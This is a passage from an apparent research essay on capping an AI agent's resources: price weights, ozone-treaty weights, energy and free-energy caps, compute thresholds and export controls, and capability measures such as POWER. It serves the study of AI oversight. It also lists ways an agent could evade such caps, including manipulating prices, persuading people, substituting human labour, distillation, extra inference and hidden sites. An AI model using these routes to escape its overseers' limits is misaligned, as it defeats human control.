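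Reswitching seems to be rare. Zonghie Han and Bertram Schefold looked for it in production data from industrial countries and found one case in several hundred comparisons. But ordinary revaluation is common, and whether it's an error depends on the purpose of the cap. When chip rents fall, an agent can trade its prepaid hours for less influence, so the total under the cap falls. The lower total is correct if the overseer is worried about what the agent could trade the hours for, but misleading if the worry is what the agent could compute with them, because the chips run as fast as ever.

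### Frozen prices, outside prices and worst-case prices

An overseer could freeze the price list on a given day so that later trades and interest rates don't affect it. But frozen prices go out of date. With H100 time frozen at January's rate, a $100,000 cap would have let an agent hold almost $150,000 worth of it by August. A moving average is a reasonable compromise. With a 30-day average, the agent in the example would have to hold the price of its credits down for most of a month. If buyers returned every day, it would need to sell 800 credits a day and would run out in under two weeks.

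If prices come from markets that the agent can't enter, it can't trade there to move them, but it may still influence them indirectly. It could push down a good's price in a market it can enter, and the fall would spread as other traders bought there and sold where the price was higher. It may also persuade someone else to trade, or publish a false report about a chip's defects. The Barclays traders moved LIBOR by messaging colleagues.

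Worst-case prices are harder to manipulate. The overseer values each holding at its highest plausible price, so an agent gains nothing by pushing the market price down. In October, for example, the overseer might have used Nebius's $4.50 an hour for an H100 instead of the $2.74 that customers typically paid. A $100,000 cap would then have allowed about 22,000 hours instead of 36,000. The added security might justify the stricter limit. But if the rule uses the highest price of the past year, one agent could make a single trade at $10 an hour and leave its competitors over their limits for a year.

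All of these replies need a price to start from, so they don't apply to trust or private knowledge. The overseer would have to choose weights for those directly.

### Weights from chemistry

Official weights worked poorly for banks, but they have worked much better in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. The treaty caps each country's total production and consumption of each group of similar chemicals. Within a group, each chemical is weighted by its ozone-depleting potential, which is the ozone that a kilogram of it destroys compared with a kilogram of CFC-11, a refrigerant and foam-blowing gas. Because CFC-113 has a weight of 0.8, a country that gave up a tonne of CFC-11 could make 1.25 tonnes of CFC-113 instead.

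The original treaty required industrial countries to halve their CFC total by the end of the 1990s, and later revisions lowered the limit to zero. Governments have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the treaty controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

Manufacturers largely switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine or bromine and so do almost nothing to ozone. Their official weight was zero, and production grew quickly. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 put them under a separate cap, weighted by global warming potential, which compares the warming from a kilogram of gas over 100 years with that from a kilogram of carbon dioxide. Countries are to cut the weighted total by 80% to 85% over the following decades.

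| Chemical | Ozone weight | Warming weight |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 1 | 4,750 |
| CFC-12 | 1 | 10,900 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,810 |
| HFC-134a | 0 | 1,430 |
| HFC-32 | 0 | 675 |

The cap seems to have pushed activity towards HFCs, which had no weight. Replacing a tonne of CFC-12 with a tonne of HFC-134a also cut the warming effect by 87%, so the switch helped both the ozone layer and the climate until growing demand began to offset the gain. Governments still took 29 years to give HFCs a weight. Car makers have since moved to HFO-1234yf, a newer coolant that causes very little warming but breaks down into a long-lasting acid, which neither the ozone weights nor the warming weights cover.

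### Why the ozone weights held

The weights came from chemistry, so no company could change them by trading. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments had few factories to watch, and many of those companies could profit from selling the replacements. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund paid poorer countries to convert their factories. Scientists could also check official reports against measurements of the atmosphere. In 2018 they found that CFC-11 was declining more slowly than it should have been. They traced much of the increase in emissions to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

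Accurate weights alone weren't enough. Under a separate United Nations scheme, factories earned carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22. Each tonne counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which made the credits worth far more than the cost of destroying the gas. Lambert Schneider found in 2011 that some plants produced more HFC-23 when they could earn credits for it and less when they couldn't. Unlike a cap on total production, the scheme paid for reductions from a level that the factories could influence.

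The treaty also had an advantage that an overseer of AI agents may lack. Refrigerator makers wanted cooling and had no interest in destroying ozone, so a substitute with a weight of zero could give them what they wanted and spare the ozone layer. But the overseer worries about general resources because of the same property that makes them useful to the agent. If the overseer gives influence a weight of zero and the agent switches to it, the agent still gets the ability that the overseer was trying to limit.

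Official weights are more promising against one specific harm. To stop an agent from flooding people with unwanted sales messages, an overseer could weight phone calls, texts and emails by how much each bothers the recipient. An agent whose only goal is to sell something could then switch to advertising on websites, just as refrigerator makers switched to HFCs.

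## A joint cap counted in free energy

Free energy might give every resource a weight that, like the ozone weights, trading can't change. It is the part of a system's energy that can do work, such as lifting a load or driving a current through a chip. For a system at a fixed temperature,

F = U − TS

where U is the system's internal energy, T is the temperature and S is its entropy, which is larger the more microscopic arrangements the system could be in. A cylinder of compressed air at room temperature contains almost exactly the energy that the same air would have after escaping into the room. It can drive a drill because its molecules are confined to a smaller space, so its entropy is lower and its free energy higher.

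Under this proposal, an overseer would add up the free energy an agent uses for all purposes and limit the total. The limit has to apply to energy used rather than fuel held, because an agent that draws power from the grid holds almost no fuel.

### Why free energy looks like the right unit

Every physical act uses some free energy, at least in practice, so no resource falls completely outside the count. An agent also can't reduce how much a joule counts toward the cap by selling energy to an accomplice just before an inspection.

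The theory is encouraging too. Brandão, Horodecki and colleagues (2011), in *The Resource Theory of Quantum States Out of Thermal Equilibrium*, proved that at a fixed temperature free energy alone determines long-run conversion rates. If F₀ is a system's free energy once it has reached equilibrium with its surroundings, the rate from x to y is

R(x → y) = (F(x) − F₀) / (F(y) − F₀)

If an x can do 6 joules of work and a y can do 2, an x converts into three y's and back without loss, so a single weight per resource is enough.

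The proof assumes an idealised agent that has many copies of every system, can carry out any operation that conserves energy, and has unlimited access to surroundings at the fixed temperature. *A Resource Theory for Work and Heat* (2016) equates such surroundings with an infinite reservoir of heat, and without one it has to track energy and entropy separately. For conversions of a single system, *The role of quantum information in thermodynamics* (2015) needs a family of measures, of which free energy is only one.

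### From energy certificates to exergy

People have proposed running an economy on a physical unit before. In 1919 the American researcher Howard Scott formed a group of engineers to survey North America's energy use, and the Technocracy movement grew out of its ideas in the 1930s. In *The Energy Certificate* (1938), Harold Fezer called energy "the only common denominator" of all goods and services and proposed replacing money with certificates. Their total would equal the energy available for personal consumption, and every adult over 25 would get an equal share. The movement's textbook, Technocracy Incorporated's *Technocracy Study Course*, also covers the certificates. The geologist M. King Hubbert probably wrote most of it.

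Fezer proposed a joint cap on each person's consumption. He saw that it would fail if people could trade their allowances, so nobody would be allowed to sell, lend, save or give away a certificate, and unused ones would expire. Each certificate would also record what the holder bought, down to the size and style of a pair of shoes. No government adopted the scheme.

Plain energy is a poor unit, however, because it doesn't measure how much work the energy can do. A bath of 150 litres at 40°C holds about 3.5 kilowatt-hours (kWh) more energy than the same water at a room temperature of 20°C. An ideal engine could get only about 0.11 kWh of work out of it, whereas 3.5 kWh of electricity can do almost 3.5 kWh of work. Engineers therefore use exergy, the most work that a system can do while coming into equilibrium with its surroundings. Exergy is closely related to free energy but also accounts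 for the pressure and chemistry of the surroundings. *Exergy for Resource Accounting* proposes it as a common unit for energy, materials and information. The proposal is less convincing for information than for the other two, because exergy measures the quantity of information and not its content.

### The least energy that computing needs

Free energy also puts a limit on computing. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing information always releases heat. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and a program resets it to 0. The cell could have been in either of two states and is now in one, so its entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. Heat Q raises their entropy by Q/T, which gives

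Q ≥ kT ln 2

Erasing one bit at 27°C takes at least about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so it is enough for at most about 1.25 × 10²⁷ erasures.

The bound applies only to operations that erase information. An AND gate that outputs 0 could have had any of three input pairs, so it discards information. A reversible gate keeps enough information to run backwards and could in principle use less energy than Landauer's minimum. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) presents algorithms for reversible computers and notes that ideas from reversible computing already save some energy in ordinary chips. Strictly speaking, then, an energy cap sets no upper limit on computation, although a fully reversible computer would need very different hardware.

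Current chips use far more energy than the bound requires. According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt site with its new Rubin chips can perform 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That is about 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, or 220 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. An operation erases many bits, but even if it erased a thousand, the chips would use over 200,000 times the minimum.

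Ordinary chips will probably stop becoming more energy-efficient well before they reach Landauer's limit, because they also use energy to charge wires and store bits reliably. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the ceiling at about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, aiming only for accuracy within a factor of ten. NVIDIA's figures imply 1.4 × 10¹³ for a whole Rubin site, so there may be room for a 300-fold improvement.

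### A fixed cap that loosens every year

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the rate in its title. Epoch AI's figures for the largest AI data centre provide a rough check. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, by Epoch AI's count, and the record for power has doubled every ten months, according to its *AI energy use*. Together these imply that computing per watt at the largest sites grows about 1.4-fold a year.

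At that pace, a fixed energy cap allows 5.4 times as many operations after five years. To keep the number of operations constant, the overseer would have to lower the cap by 29% a year. An agent that can buy newer chips doesn't have to wait for new technology. Chips use about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, so moving from H100s to Rubins would nearly triple the computing the agent gets from the same energy.

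Software also improves. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a cap meant to hold the number of simple tasks constant would have to shrink by at least 90% a year. But newer uses such as agents and video can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text, so the cap would constrain an agent doing demanding work more than the figure for simple tasks suggests.

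### Influence and knowledge at almost no energy

The main difficulty is that a message's effect hardly depends on its energy. In the donation experiment described earlier, fundraising conversations and unrelated ones of the same length would have used about the same energy, but the fundraising ones led people to give more.

Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A conversation with five replies would take 3 watt-hours. An average American household uses about 29 kWh a day, enough for nearly 10,000 such conversations. A stronger model might use ten times as much energy per reply, but the same 29 kWh would still be enough for almost 1,000 conversations. A cap low enough to prevent conversations on this scale would leave the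 agent with too little energy for most useful work.

The number of conversations may not matter much. If an agent asks its overseer to raise the cap, the request uses the same energy whether or not the overseer agrees.

For an overseer, energy use is also a poor measure of how much an agent writes. *The real energy use of agentic AI* (Skeptical Science, 2026) reports that a coding agent used 3.2 billion tokens in eight weeks. It used most of them to reread its own working memory, and only about 0.4% were text that the article's writer saw.

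Free energy is also a poor measure of knowledge. A ten-digit account number holds about 33 bits of information, which can yield at most 10⁻¹⁹ joules of work at room temperature, the same as ten digits that don't give access to anything.

This is consistent with the theorem that free energy fixes every conversion rate, because the theorem assumes an agent that can carry out any operation that conserves energy. Writing the right account number into a memory is one of those operations, and it takes almost no free energy. But a real agent doesn't know which digits to write. The theory assumes the agent already has that knowledge, so an overseer can't use the theory to work out how much the knowledge is worth.

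### Whose energy counts

Suppose an agent emails an order for a tonne of aluminium. The email takes perhaps a watt-hour, while smelting the metal takes roughly 14,000 kWh. If the overseer counts only the agent's own electricity, the agent can use money to get around the cap. If the smelter's energy counts too, the overseer needs reliable figures from every supplier and has to decide whether the smelter would have made that tonne anyway.

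The boundary is unclear even within computing. Mytton notes in *AI data center energy in 2026* that an agent can turn one request into many model calls, tool calls and checks, so measuring only the first prompt misses most of the work that follows. Much of that work also runs on ordinary processors, storage and networks. Kolasi and Damiani (2026) argue in *The Global Energy and Emissions Footprint of AI Diffusion* that AI's climate footprint is more than five times what earlier reports found. This is their own estimate, published on a blog, but it gives an idea of how far reasonable-looking totals can differ. Koomey and Masanet write in *Understanding AI Energy Use* that the operation of AI systems is usually the easiest part to analyse and that the wider effects of using them are deeply uncertain.

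Human help is harder still to count. A person's body uses about 100 watts, so eight hours of work comes to 0.8 kWh, whether the person is digging a ditch or drafting a merger agreement. Fezer left human energy out of his accounts because it made up less than 2% of the total. But for an agent under an energy cap, hiring people would be an obvious substitute for computing.

An overseer could give influence some weight by counting the energy that people use because an agent persuaded them to act. For example, 10,000 people who each drive 20 kilometres to a rally burn well over 100,000 kWh of petrol. But if the agent persuades 10,000 people to change their votes, they use hardly any extra energy, and the votes may matter more than the rally.

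### A limit on large-scale computing and industry

The best reply is that an energy cap can be useful without measuring influence. It can set an outer limit on activities that require a lot of energy, while other rules deal with persuasion and private data.

Ostrovsky puts a recent frontier training run at about 10²⁶ operations. On Rubin chips running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, that would use about 43 gigawatt-hours (GWh). The table shows what an agent could do under a cap of 1 GWh, roughly what 94 American households use in a year. The figure for agent requests comes from *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?*, an Our World in Data article that draws on the IEA's estimates.

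| Activity | Energy needed | What 1 GWh allows |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training run | 43 GWh | About 2% of a run |
| Training run the size of Chinchilla's | 0.26 GWh | About four runs |
| Smelting aluminium | 14 kWh per kilogram | About 70 tonnes |
| Agent requests that involve reasoning | 50 watt-hours each | 20 million requests |
| Persuasive conversations of five replies | 3 watt-hours each | About 330 million conversations |

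The cap would stop an agent from training a frontier model or running a large smelter, but would allow it about one conversation with each person in the United States. The cap would need regular tightening, at least for computing. If the agent could train with four-bit numbers at the speed NVIDIA lists, the frontier run would take only about 5 GWh. But aluminium smelters already use only two to three times the theoretical minimum energy, so no improvement could raise the 70 tonnes the agent could make under the cap much above 170.

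Energy limits already slow the growth of computing without stopping it. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes shortages of gas turbines, transformers and grid connections. Developers can sometimes build their own supply, and xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre into operation in 122 days. The IEA still expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030. If chips did 40% more computing per unit of electricity each year, total computing would grow about 16-fold over that period. Even if governments froze AI's electricity use at its 2025 level, computing could grow more than fivefold.

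Whether an overseer could enforce the cap depends on where the agent runs. The largest sites are hard to hide, since a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much electricity as about a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. But in September 2026 Epoch AI's public tracker, *AI data centers*, covered only an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, across 86 sites. A frontier run spread over three months would draw only about 20 megawatts, less than a thousandth of the roughly 30 gigawatts that AI data centres could draw worldwide at the end of 2025. A secret site of that size would still need a substantial grid connection or its own generators, which a utility or an inspector could notice.

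At a shared one-gigawatt site, the same run would be 2% of the load, and the electricity meter wouldn't show which customer was responsible. The overseer would need the operator's records of who used which chips and for how long, and it could use those records to cap chip-hours directly.

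## Capping the resource that is hardest to replace

If some resource had no substitute, an overseer could cap that resource alone. Every way of reaching the agent's goal would use it, so the overseer would need neither a set of weights nor a way to measure influence. Most resources are convertible, but this reply requires only one exception. An agent could get around a cap by buying more of the resource or by doing the job with something else, so both must be impossible for the exception.

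### How much a substitute can do

Economists often model substitution with a formula in which the elasticity is constant. Let K be the amount of the capped resource, L the amount of an uncapped one and Y the output:

Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much K matters compared with L. The number ρ sets how easily K and L can replace each other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ).

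Suppose a is 0.5 and the agent starts with one unit of each resource, which gives an output of 1. The overseer then holds K at 1 while L grows. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L)

As L grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so output approaches 2 but never exceeds it. At an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5, and a hundredfold increase in L raises output to (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30.

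| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the L | Output with unlimited L | L needed to make up for losing half of K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | No amount is enough |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | No amount is enough |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 | 2.3 times |
| 1 | 10 | No limit | 2 times |
| 2 | 30 | No limit | 1.7 times |

When the elasticity is below 1, there is always a ceiling on output, but close to 1 it is too high to be useful. At 0.9, the agent could raise its output 512-fold without any more of the capped resource. A single cap therefore works only if the elasticity is well below 1. Above 1, the agent can do without K altogether, and at 2 it needs only four times as much L to replace it. The two estimates for compute and research staff are 2.58 and about 0, and a cap on compute would work under the second but not the first.

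Real elasticities also vary with the amounts involved. A little extra compute can make up for losing the first part of a dataset, but no amount can make up for further losses once the agent reaches the data floor. A loose cap on a resource may therefore have almost no effect even where a tight one would work.

### Fissile material and fishing boats

Nuclear weapons are the model case for a single cap. A fission bomb needs uranium or plutonium that can sustain a fast chain reaction, and no amount of money or conventional explosive can replace that material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. The threshold is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. For less enriched uranium, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, because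 the holder would still have to enrich it.

Countries may hold far more than this for power stations if inspectors can account for it. In 2015 Iran agreed to an actual cap of 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to at most 3.67%. That amount contains about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, a tenth of a significant quantity. The agreement also limited Iran's centrifuges, the machines that would enrich this uranium further for use in a bomb. Iran kept to both limits until 2019, the year after the United States left the agreement. The caps failed because Iran stopped observing them, not because it found a substitute for uranium.

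No state can build a nuclear weapon without fissile material, but skill can reduce the amount it needs. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and the American government has since said that 4 kg can be enough. Enrichment technology has changed much more than bomb design. Centrifuges use about a fiftieth of the electricity of the diffusion plants that came before them, which makes an enrichment plant far easier to hide.

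Fishing boats are also easy to count, but owners found ways to catch more with fewer of them. In 1969 Canada limited the number of boats licensed to catch salmon in British Columbia because there were too many for the available fish. Owners replaced small boats with larger ones. The government then limited tonnage, and owners bought stronger engines, better nets and electronics for finding fish. The number of boats fell while the money invested in the fleet rose.

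### Why regulators count compute

Compute, like fissile material, is easy to count and control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why regulators prefer it to data or algorithms: outsiders can detect the buildings and power that large training runs need, governments can deny people access to chips, and operations are easy to count. Chip production is also concentrated. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips and get their most specialised equipment and memory from only a handful of suppliers.

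The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. At October's H100 rental price and 40% of peak speed, that much compute costs about $20 million. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*, the Commission can revise the threshold as technology changes.

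In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's 2025 law uses the same threshold. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the compute counted toward it includes later fine-tuning (further training to adapt a finished model). Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. A new company with rich investors and few customers could therefore cross the compute threshold without having to publish one.

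A developer that crosses one of these thresholds takes on duties but may keep training, so none of them is a cap in the sense used so far. Ansari adds that regulators have relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them. A real cap on training would still need the same definitions, so the ways developers stay under a threshold show how they might get round a cap.

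### How the thresholds erode

Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given level of capability requires. Barnett cites estimates of this reduction ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about two years at the lower rate, or seven months at the higher one. Even the lower rate is far faster than the fall in the amount of plutonium needed for a weapon, since decades of weapons research reduced the publicly stated requirement by about a third.

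A developer can also start from a model that someone else has already trained. In distillation, it trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model gains some of the larger one's abilities, and training it takes much less compute than training the larger one did. Other options are to fine-tune an existing model or build parts of it into a new one.

The remaining route is to use more compute when running a model, which is called inference. A model can reason for longer about a problem, or attempt it many times and choose the best answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites research suggesting that ten times as much inference often improves performance as much as three to ten times as much training compute. He turns this into a rule of thumb:

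effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute performs roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. The first is well below the European and Californian thresholds, and the second is well above both.

The cost of this route depends on how often the agent needs the extra capability. Suppose an ordinary answer from the smaller model costs one cent, so an answer that uses 10,000 times the compute costs $100. Training the larger model would cost about $1.9 billion at October's H100 rental price. Longer inference is therefore cheaper for anyone who needs fewer than about 19 million such answers, which includes an agent with one important problem to solve but not a company with a popular chatbot.

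Ord also writes that many methods stop improving results beyond some amount of inference, and that passing this plateau takes further research. Inference also helps most where the model can check its answers, as in mathematics and programming. But developers were already raising the amount of inference at which the plateau begins when he wrote, and OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

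Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the threshold regimes he surveys impose no duties based on the compute used after deployment. Ord explains that counting this compute would be awkward, because a training threshold applies to a model, whereas a threshold that counted inference would depend on what each user did with the model. He suggests a lower training threshold for models trained to benefit from long inference, but thinks this would make the rule more complicated and its boundary less clear.

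Ansari also rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling inference. The technology for 15 of them is in commercial use, but he judged none adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. His ratings cover large commercial providers, so they are little help with a model on someone's own machine. Overseeing a single agent may be easier, because a meter on all the agent's chip use would cover both training and inference. That meter would still miss any model the agent used through another company's service.

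### Whether a compute cap would slow better algorithms

If researchers need a lot of compute to discover better algorithms, a strict cap would also slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it. Barnett tested this in the 2025 study of 36 innovations mentioned earlier. For each innovation, he added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it and recorded the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many innovations would have fit under caps of different sizes.

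Only very tight caps made much difference. A cap on total operations equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have blocked about half of the innovations, the same share as the eight-H100 cap. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Repeating them on a single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would take 28 hours and cost $77 at October's rental price.

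It also matters whether a cap limits operations or hardware. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no operations to test, because they rearrange the same calculations to run faster. A limit on operations would not have affected them. But some of them need many chips at once. ZeRO, which spreads the training of a model over many chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s, so a limit on hardware might have stopped it.

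The study leaves out failed experiments, along with many of the later tests at larger scale and methods that developers apply after the main training run, so it understates how much compute the research used. But researchers under a cap would waste less compute and look for ideas that need less of it. If past growth continues, Barnett expects the typical innovation in 2028 to use about 1,000 H100s, so a cap at that level might start to slow research. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

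Those export controls are the closest thing so far to a test of a compute cap. The rules that the United States issued in October 2022 restricted sales to China of chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections, until new rules in October 2023 covered those as well. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these slower-connected chips and wrote software that reduced the time lost to the connections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, which is less than half the European threshold.

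This looks like engineering partly substituting for chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Scher and colleagues estimate that if American companies stopped, the nearest Chinese one would catch up in around six months. Nobody knows how large that gap would have been without the controls. This is also an imperfect test, because Chinese companies could rent chips abroad or obtain smuggled ones.

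### Widening the cap

Rule-makers have tried to include some of the substitutes in the count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to add the compute they use to generate private synthetic data, including any data they discard. Developers may leave out the compute used to train the larger model in distillation, to do exploratory research that leads to more efficient training, and to generate publicly accessible synthetic data.

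Suppose a developer trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, all generated by a model with 500 billion parameters. Training takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter per token, which adds 10²⁵ FLOP and puts the small model just over the European threshold. If those 10 trillion tokens were only a tenth of what the large model generated, the total would be about 10²⁶ FLOP. But if the text is on a public website, the guidelines, read literally, exclude the compute used to generate it, so the total falls back to 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission says the list of exclusions may change.

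Fine-tuning has a separate test. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. This test also misses changes that use much less compute but can matter a great deal. According to the California State Assembly, a state bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered any model made by using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a covered model.

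New York's RAISE Act originally covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million (DLA Piper, 2025). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended law dropped this clause and adopted California's definition. Lawmakers therefore left out a substitute they had already identified. The shared definition is easier for companies to follow, but it makes the threshold easier to get around.

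Proposals for international treaties go further. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval for those above 10²² FLOP. For further training of an existing model, the ban would start at 10²³ FLOP. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site, a limit that serves much the same purpose as the IAEA's significant quantity. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would take five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

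Better algorithms would soon weaken that protection. If efficiency tripled each year, after two years the same hardware could train a model as capable as one from a 10²⁴ run in about 200 days. If efficiency rose 60-fold a year, it could do so in 30 days after one year. The draft therefore pairs its compute limits with restrictions on research that would make AI more capable or cheating harder to detect. Monitored training runs could use only techniques on an approved list.

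Restricting research would be much harder than counting chips. Inspectors would have to interview researchers and look into secret government programmes, and people can develop useful ideas without a factory. Barnett still thinks some restrictions would be necessary if governments wanted to hold back AI for more than a few months. He expects enforcement to be easier because few people can advance the frontier, but only until AI systems can do the research themselves. Scher and colleagues also worry that a ban on current methods would encourage researchers to invent an approach that the definitions don't cover.

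A simpler response is to keep lowering the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that experts adjust it whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than before. This seems sensible while progress is gradual. But each reduction brings more people under the rule, and Barnett notes that compute limits would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model.

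### Finding the hardest resource to replace

Compute may be the best resource to cap before a dangerous model exists, but not afterwards. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once the model is trained, anyone who wants to use it mainly needs a copy of its parameters. The largest open models fit into about a terabyte, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. The parameters would then be the hardest resource to replace, but also about the worst one to try to cap, because anyone who has the file can copy it.

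Which resource is hardest to replace also depends on the agent's goal. An agent needs chips to train a better model, but it needs the account number to empty a particular bank account.

An overseer could measure this directly. It would choose tasks close to the ones it fears and record how well the agent does with its normal resources. It would then halve one resource at a time and give the agent plenty of the others. For those tasks, the hardest resource to replace is the one whose loss the agent can't make up, or can only make up with enormous amounts of something else. If two resources matter equally and the agent needs 2.3 times as much of one to replace half of the other, the elasticity is about 0.8, as shown in the table above. The overseer should also try deeper cuts, since the elasticity may fall as the resource runs short.

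Records can help when experiments are impractical. In a 1991 paper, the economist Diane Dupont used data from British Columbia's salmon fleet to study how far owners could replace restricted inputs with unrestricted ones. An overseer could study an agent in a similar way from logs of its spending, chip use and results, provided that prices or limits had changed enough to show how the agent responds.

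A short test will make every resource look harder to replace than it is. Over a weekend, an agent can use only the substitutes it already knows, but over six months it might find a better algorithm, build up a following or persuade a company to lend it chips. The overseer could run longer tests in a controlled setting, but the most informative ones would also be the most dangerous, because they would reward the agent for finding ways around the cap. It would be safer for human researchers to look for substitutes first and give the agent only the ones they find. They would have to repeat the search whenever a new model or training method appeared, and they could still miss a substitute that the agent would have found.

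## Capping what an agent could attain instead of what it holds

An overseer could also limit what an agent is able to achieve, whatever resources it holds. If the worry is that the agent will train a dangerous model, the overseer estimates how large a model the agent could train from its present position if it tried, and intervenes if that size is too large. The estimate includes the compute the agent could buy with its money and the processor time its supporters would lend. It also accounts for the agent substituting one resource for another, because it covers every way the agent could train the model.

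In Dolgov and Durfee's model, a set of resources is worth whatever the best plan it makes possible would achieve, so a delivery truck is worth the extra revenue it brings in. A second truck may be worth nothing to a firm with one driver, but a fixed weight per truck would value it the same as the first.

### Equal resources and unequal abilities

The economist Amartya Sen made a similar argument about people in his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*. He objected to judging equality by income or goods alone, because people differ in what they can do with the same goods. A bicycle, for example, doesn't help a paralysed person get around. Sen proposed comparing people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. Writers in this tradition use the term "conversion factors" for whatever determines how well a person turns goods into capabilities, such as health, roads and social customs.

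Sen wanted to expand people's capabilities and an overseer wants to limit an agent's, but both have to measure them. Two agents that each have 40 hours of processor time have equal holdings. If one has an algorithm that is ten times as efficient, a cap of 40 hours may contain only the less efficient one.

### Three ways to measure options

AI safety researchers have turned this idea into formulas. A reward function R represents a goal by assigning a number to every state of the world. Let V*(s) be the highest total reward an agent in state s can expect, with rewards discounted by a factor of γ for each step of delay.

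Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, averaged this best value over many goals. For a probability distribution D over reward functions,

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over D of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's starting state, which it can't control. The factor in front turns the total into something like a reward per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two draws.

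Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a penalty on changes in these best values. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave an agent a main task and a set of auxiliary goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best value it can expect for auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

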